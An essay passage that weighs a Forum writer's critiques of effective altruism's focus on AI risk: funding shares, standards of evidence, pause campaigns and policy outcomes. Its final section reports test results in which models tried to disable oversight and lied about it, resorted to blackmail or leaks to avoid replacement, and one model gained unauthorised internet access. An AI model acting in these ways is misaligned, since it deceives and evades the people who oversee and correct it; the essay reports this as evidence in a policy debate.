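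One commenter on the note argued that cluelessness defeats the impartial case for every cause, longtermist or not, because even a bednet changes who is born, how populations grow and what later generations do, and nobody can say whether those effects are good on balance. The commenter thought it might be defensible to set the long-run effects aside and choose whatever does the most good in the near term, but was not personally convinced. Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Hilary Greaves had tentatively drawn the opposite conclusion to JWS's, that cluelessness is a reason to consider giving to longtermist funds. If the long run matters most and the side effects of ordinary charity are unpredictable, it may be better to aim at the long run directly. This commenter shared some of JWS's worry, however, and often found it hard to tell longtermist projects apart from the PlayPump,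 a roundabout that was supposed to pump water for African villages as children played on it. The PlayPump became EA's standard example of an appealing charity that does not work.

So cluelessness only helps JWS if near-term effects should count for more, and JWS did not defend that step. Even then, it does not affect the case for AI safety based on people alive today. The harder problem for AI safety is that its near-term effects might also be bad. In June 2024, Oliver Habryka said he worried that EA was hastening dangerous AI by helping the companies that build it, and that it was making a government slowdown less likely. He guessed, with extremely low confidence, that EA was irrelevant to what he cared about in about half of possible worlds, bad in 30% and good in 20%. Habryka took AI risk far more seriously than JWS did, so sceptics of AI risk were not the only people who doubted that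 EA's work on AI was helping.

### The "mandate of heaven"

JWS also thought EA had given AI so much weight for bad reasons. In their notes on EA Global London, posted on 4 June 2024, JWS wrote that the Bay Area version of EA, devoted almost exclusively to AI and the long term, had lost the "mandate of heaven" but still controlled much of the community's money and power. In Chinese political thought, the mandate is a virtuous ruler's right to rule, which heaven grants and can take away. JWS meant that this part of EA had lost the trust of ordinary members. They linked some of EA's recent scandals and bad decisions to the turn towards AI, and wanted members to stop deferring to the leadership, especially on AI.

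JWS's evidence came mostly from conversations at the conference. Many people JWS met thought AI safety was important but not overwhelmingly so, and nobody seemed to hold extreme doomer beliefs. Several were uneasy about how much community-building money went to longtermism and AI, though JWS said they did not know whether these stories were representative. JWS also reported that many attendees had noticed a tension in the opening speech by Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for EA, which runs the conference. He promised to put EA's principles first, but also expected AI to remain the main focus. JWS asked how members could push back, but got no clear answer.

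JWS acknowledged that they had probably met a skewed group. Joseph Miller, who also attended, thought the result was "basically entirely selection effects", because almost everyone he spoke to was a doomer to some extent. Two other commenters noted that the London event is the least longtermist of the main EA conferences. According to figures Lorenzo Buonanno posted from the conference app, only 14% of attendees came from the United States. The conference is therefore a poor place to measure support for the Bay Area's views, and JWS's and Miller's impressions more or less cancel out.

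JWS had also written that AI safety was clearly no longer "neglected" within EA, and possibly not outside it. Ben Millwood objected that this depends on how much attention the problem ought to get. If it deserved as much as climate change, it would still be neglected even if EA worked on nothing else. He added that far fewer people worked on AI safety than on making AI more powerful. JWS agreed that what matters is neglect in the world as a whole, struck out the sentence, and said they should have written that AI safety was too large a part of EA. But that claim also depends on how large a part it ought to be.

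David Mathers, whose figure of 80 million expected deaths from a 1% risk came from this thread, listed four conditions that would justify putting AI first: the risk of extinction from AI is more than negligible, no other extinction risk is as large and neglected, the future is astronomically valuable if we survive, and AI safety work makes a real difference. He thought none of these was obvious, though many EAs believed them. JWS answered that EA had not argued for or examined these claims enough, given how much they had shaped the movement and its funding, and left the details for their planned sequence. The 80 million figure does not depend on the third condition, since it counts deaths of people already alive. JWS's question about microdooms challenges the fourth condition most.

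### Where the money and attention go now

Global health still gets the most money. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a post on the Forum, reports that about 50% of the money moved by organisations that promote effective giving went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks (up from about 20% in 2024), 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. AI's share is smaller than 30%, because the catastrophic risks category also includes other dangers such as pandemics. The post warns that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) account for about 80% of the total. The split therefore mainly reflects what a few large funders want.

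The trend over several years is harder to establish. In *Historical EA funding data* (2025), total EA grantmaking appears to fall after 2022. One commenter attributed the whole fall to global health and thought other areas had been stable or growing. But another pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the post included. Open Philanthropy's public database may also have been missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Some smaller funders give AI a much larger share of their money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, gave 86% of roughly $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

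Members' priorities are more mixed than JWS's picture of a deferential rank and file might suggest. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that in the 2024 EA Survey, at least half of respondents thought each of the main causes deserved significant resources or more. Even mental health, which got the fewest high ratings, was a top or near-top priority for 19%. The survey cannot show whether people reached their views by themselves or took them from leaders.

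JWS was right that AI and similar risks receive a lot of EA's money, and the share has grown since they wrote, though they wanted it to shrink. But these risks do not get most of the money, and one cannot tell from the figures whether their share is too large. Rethink Priorities' recently launched Cross-Cause Fund is closer to what JWS had in mind. It pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* describes it as the first of its kind.

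## Is the evidence strong enough to justify restricting or pausing AI?

JWS thought that people worried about AI had sought political power based on untested arguments. The criticism starts with how rationalists form their estimates. In the October 2023 note, JWS had already objected to near-certainty about doom, purely theoretical safety research and limiting the debate to a few vetted people. All three habits make errors harder to find. Nobody can run an experiment on a theory about systems that don't exist yet, and a small group of like-minded people will miss objections that outsiders would raise.

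JWS put the point more fully in 2025, shortly before writing *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*. titotal had published a long critique of the forecasting model behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. JWS, who had commented on a draft, called AI safety "an intense case of the underdetermination of theory given evidence", meaning that the few available observations fit many incompatible theories. A central piece of evidence for rapid progress was a graph from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. JWS noted that titotal had found six different stories to fit the graph's 11 data points. JWS concluded that the model gave no reason to expect an intelligence explosion to anyone who did not already expect one.

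When another commenter seemed to suggest that a rough model is better than none, JWS disagreed, arguing that a formal forecast can be worse than no forecast because it looks more reliable than it is. JWS mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson's formal forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics paper that people had cited in support of austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error in it.

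This is a fair criticism of precise forecasts, but thin evidence does not favour the optimists. Someone who can't tell which theory is right should spread their probability widely, including some on catastrophe. JWS wrote that they knew no way to improve the debate except to "let reality adjudicate the winners", which is a bad method if one possible result is that everyone dies. JWS found this frustrating and wondered whether rival camps could design tests together.

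### What sceptics mean by "Pascalian"

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Sceptics often call the case for acting on AI risk "Pascalian", and people worried about AI usually reply that their probabilities are not tiny. On 16 October 2024, JWS argued that this reply misses the complaint. JWS thought the sceptics were bothered that Pascal's argument works without any evidence about whether God exists, and that they objected to acting on "subjective beliefs alone", especially where politics and power were involved. Telling such a sceptic that the risk is 5% rather than 0.001% will not change their mind, because they want to know what observations the 5% is based on. JWS was describing other people's view, but plainly sympathised with it.

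Michael St. Jules replied that a career in AI safety seemed Pascalian to him. He estimated that one person's work would avert at most 50 microdooms, meaning a 50-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and said he would not devote his life to a religion on such odds. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that this is 1 in 20,000, and that nobody calls it Pascalian to buy a ticket at those odds in a lottery that pays out more than it takes in. He added that people also vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might make nuclear war less likely. St. Jules answered that it depends on how much of one's life is at stake. He did not consider voting Pascalian, because it takes an hour, but said a whole career in nuclear policy would be.

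The exchange is useful to someone choosing a career, but it left JWS's point about evidence unanswered. The best answer is that nobody can have a track record of human extinctions. Governments prepare for nuclear war between great powers without having seen one, and few people think they should wait. So it only makes sense to demand evidence for the steps of the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their developers or resist correction, which researchers can test. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the policy, since a law that makes companies report accidents needs much less support than a worldwide ban. JWS did not say how much evidence would be enough for either.

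### Power without legitimacy

In May 2023, after that year's EA Global London, JWS welcomed how quickly the public had reacted to AI and how little partisan division there was over it. They thought governance might matter at least as much as technical research over the next 6 to 12 months, but warned that the opportunity might not last.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman six months later. During the crisis, JWS wrote that the board might be able to justify itself if it could prove that the company was heading into imminent danger, "but then why not say that?" The Forum user Sharmake suspected that the board had no such proof, and thought people in AI safety had got away with very weak standards of evidence for years and could not make a case that would satisfy a company or a court. Lukas Gloor, another user, thought the board must have known far more than people on the Forum did. Sharmake later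 disavowed their own comment because the firing had apparently not been about safety. We can therefore learn little from the episode about the evidence for AI risk, although the board's failure to explain itself still damaged people's trust.

On 20 July 2024, a week after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, JWS posted a note on Silicon Valley's turn towards him, which they called partly "an own goal of the AI Safety movement". They argued that the movement had played an "inside game", seeking influence among officials, and had neglected the "outside game" of winning public support for using that influence. The effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, had made their case on social media and met little resistance. JWS thought many people in the industry had seen the OpenAI firing as "a doomer coup", and the firing had destroyed JWS's own trust in many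 senior AI safety figures. They concluded that people cannot expect to wield power successfully unless they also have legitimacy.

Iyngkarran Kumar agreed that the movement had failed to answer its critics, but thought this was because it had been too polite. He thought that careful analysis does badly on Twitter, and wanted more pieces like the essay Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had published in Time in March 2023. JWS disagreed, saying that standards of evidence in AI safety were "too low relative to the attempts to wield power". They were thinking especially of proposals that might make it a crime to release existing open models, which anyone can download and modify. JWS added that if the field had been right, its arguments would have been more convincing.

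That last step is weak. People reject good arguments for many reasons, including money, and JWS themselves thought much of the industry dismissed AI safety because they did not expect superintelligence soon. Being outnumbered on that question does not show that the safety movement is wrong about it.

JWS's example of an unanswered critic was 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer whose article argued that many AI safety organisations had tried to criminalise existing open models. JWS had seen no good rebuttal and took that as a sign that there wasn't one. Greenblatt replied that at least two people had offered to talk to 1a3orn, who did not appear to have answered. JWS was glad of this and wished that 1a3orn had accepted. The offers show that the field was not ignoring 1a3orn, but they don't rebut the article.

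Greenblatt also thought JWS was "reading into twitter way too much", and David Mathers cited a New York Times report that Silicon Valley was still liberal overall. JWS conceded that Twitter was a very noisy signal. Richard Ngo defended the main claim, saying that the industry was becoming politically active, that this could reshape American politics, and that Twitter was an early sign of it. Later events favoured Ngo's view, as Trump won the election and chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI. None of this shows that the AI safety movement caused the shift, and JWS listed other causes, such as the culture wars and the industry's dislike of regulation.

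### The Time essay, PauseAI and a moratorium

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. JWS thought that Yudkowsky should say what he believed, but that the piece had "probably been harmful" to the cause. They called it the "bomb the datacenters" piece, but admitted that this was its reputation and not literally what it said. On the Forum, one commenter was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. Another user had shown the essay to friends and summarised their reactions in the comments. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but still thought it sensible to slow down drastically because experts were worried. Another wanted safeguards,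 but found the article overwrought and thought its argument had gaps. The reactions of a couple of friends are weak evidence, but they don't fit JWS's view or Kumar's very well.

The essay is the closest JWS came to a public verdict on a moratorium. No comment by JWS that names PauseAI has been found, but they wrote more than 370 comments, so one may exist. PauseAI is a campaign group that "advocates for a global moratorium on AI development", according to the EA Forum's *PauseAI* page. Its best-known American campaigner is Holly Elmore. The EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page lists her announcements of a protest against Meta in San Francisco in September 2023 and of a global protest that October. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* covers, among other topics, how large protests can create a stigma around building dangerous AI. In December 2023 JWS named her one of their Forum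 posters of the year, saying they did not always agree with her but she made "really solid points". When Kumar asked what the inside and outside games were, JWS sent him to a post by Elmore.

Beyond that, one can only infer what JWS thought. Their complaint about the missing outside game suggests some sympathy for protest, which is PauseAI's main method. Other remarks suggest doubts about a pause. JWS shared Nora Belrose's doubts about purely theoretical safety research, which were part of her case against a pause. In 2025, when former employees of the research group Epoch angered many people in EA by founding an AI company, JWS objected to treating AI "capabilities" as a single thing and pointed out that a better chess program does not raise existential risk. They might well have supported oversight of particular dangers and opposed a general halt, but they did not say so.

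Other Forum users debated a pause in November 2024, when Eevee (2024) posted *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* to ask for objections. Marcus Abramovitch preferred measures such as model registries and compulsory safety tests, which he thought would slow AI down and bring other benefits. Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, replied that such rules achieve nothing unless development stops when a model crosses a red line. He added that no other industry would be allowed to run a 1% risk of killing everyone.

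The user Matrice Jacobine answered much as JWS's sceptic would have, arguing that safety rules in other industries rest on statistics, whereas the 1% came from "multiplications of subjective-Bayesian guesses". Jacobine also thought PauseAI was copying the climate movement without having a scientific consensus behind it. Elmore replied that campaigning against an industry's attempts to confuse the public is a big part of how such a consensus forms. She has a point about politics, but campaigns can also spread false beliefs.

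The economic case for delaying AI depends heavily on how much a delay would reduce existential risk. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to bring great benefits, said that he would oppose a five-year delay if it cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points and might support one that cut it by 10. Søren Elverlin thought 10 points was about right. The two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, and neither comes from data. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the smaller cut saves 80,000 lives in expectation and the larger one saves 800 million. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, a five-year delay would mean roughly 300 million more deaths. The delay is therefore clearly worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 10 points, but at 0.001 points it is a mistake if earlier AI would have prevented even one death in a thousand.

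### What happened to the predictions

In a July 2024 note, JWS made several predictions about American policy. They thought SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, was causing a backlash and perhaps further polarisation. They also thought a Trump administration might try to have it struck down, but California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that September. One reason was that he did not want a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which resembles JWS's own complaint. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These events fit JWS's view that restrictions need better evidence and broader support, although heavy lobbying against SB 1047 could also explain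 the veto.

JWS was also right that President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers share safety test results with the government, was "certain for the chopping block". Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which is close to what JWS had feared would happen to SB 1047.

JWS was less successful in predicting public opinion, warning that support for regulation was fickle and that polarisation could destroy it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Politicians have not split neatly by party either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Still, people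 can want AI to slow down because of jobs or electricity bills, so the poll does not show that they accept the argument about extinction.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much stronger than anything JWS discussed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that it would reach systems already in use. 1a3orn had made the same complaint two years earlier. The inside game that JWS criticised has not produced a binding federal law on frontier AI, but the public has grown more worried even though the movement did not first repair its reputation in Silicon Valley.

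### Do misbehaving models supply the track record?

In December 2024 JWS had a chance to weigh some of the evidence they had asked for, when Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on OpenAI's o1. Its researchers had told models to pursue a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers planned to interfere. o1 sometimes tried to switch off its oversight, and usually denied it when questioned. JWS (2024) wrote that they were "slightly leaning" towards the sceptical reading and considered studying the report in detail, but did not expect to find the time. They also thought the reaction to Apollo's work was divided partly because the field had lost legitimacy. If so, better evidence will persuade fewer people than it should until people trust the researchers who produce it.

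The evidence has since grown. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of email accounts at fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. Such tests show that models can behave this way, which is one step in the argument for AI risk. But the researchers built the scenarios to leave few harmless options, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

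OpenAI described an unstaged incident in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It resumed with no live internet access for frontier training and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The incident shows that a leading company can fail to contain a model, but not that the model planned to escape. It also shows that a company can pause for a specific reason without agreement on p(doom).

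This record is strong enough to justify compulsory testing, incident reports and a legal power to halt training after a serious failure. It gives less support to an indefinite worldwide pause, because the inference from models that misbehave in tests to models that could overpower humanity still rests mainly on forecasts. A conditional pause of the kind Colbourn described would better answer JWS's objection, since an observed failure would trigger it. But like JWS's argument about warning shots, it depends on people noticing a failure in time.
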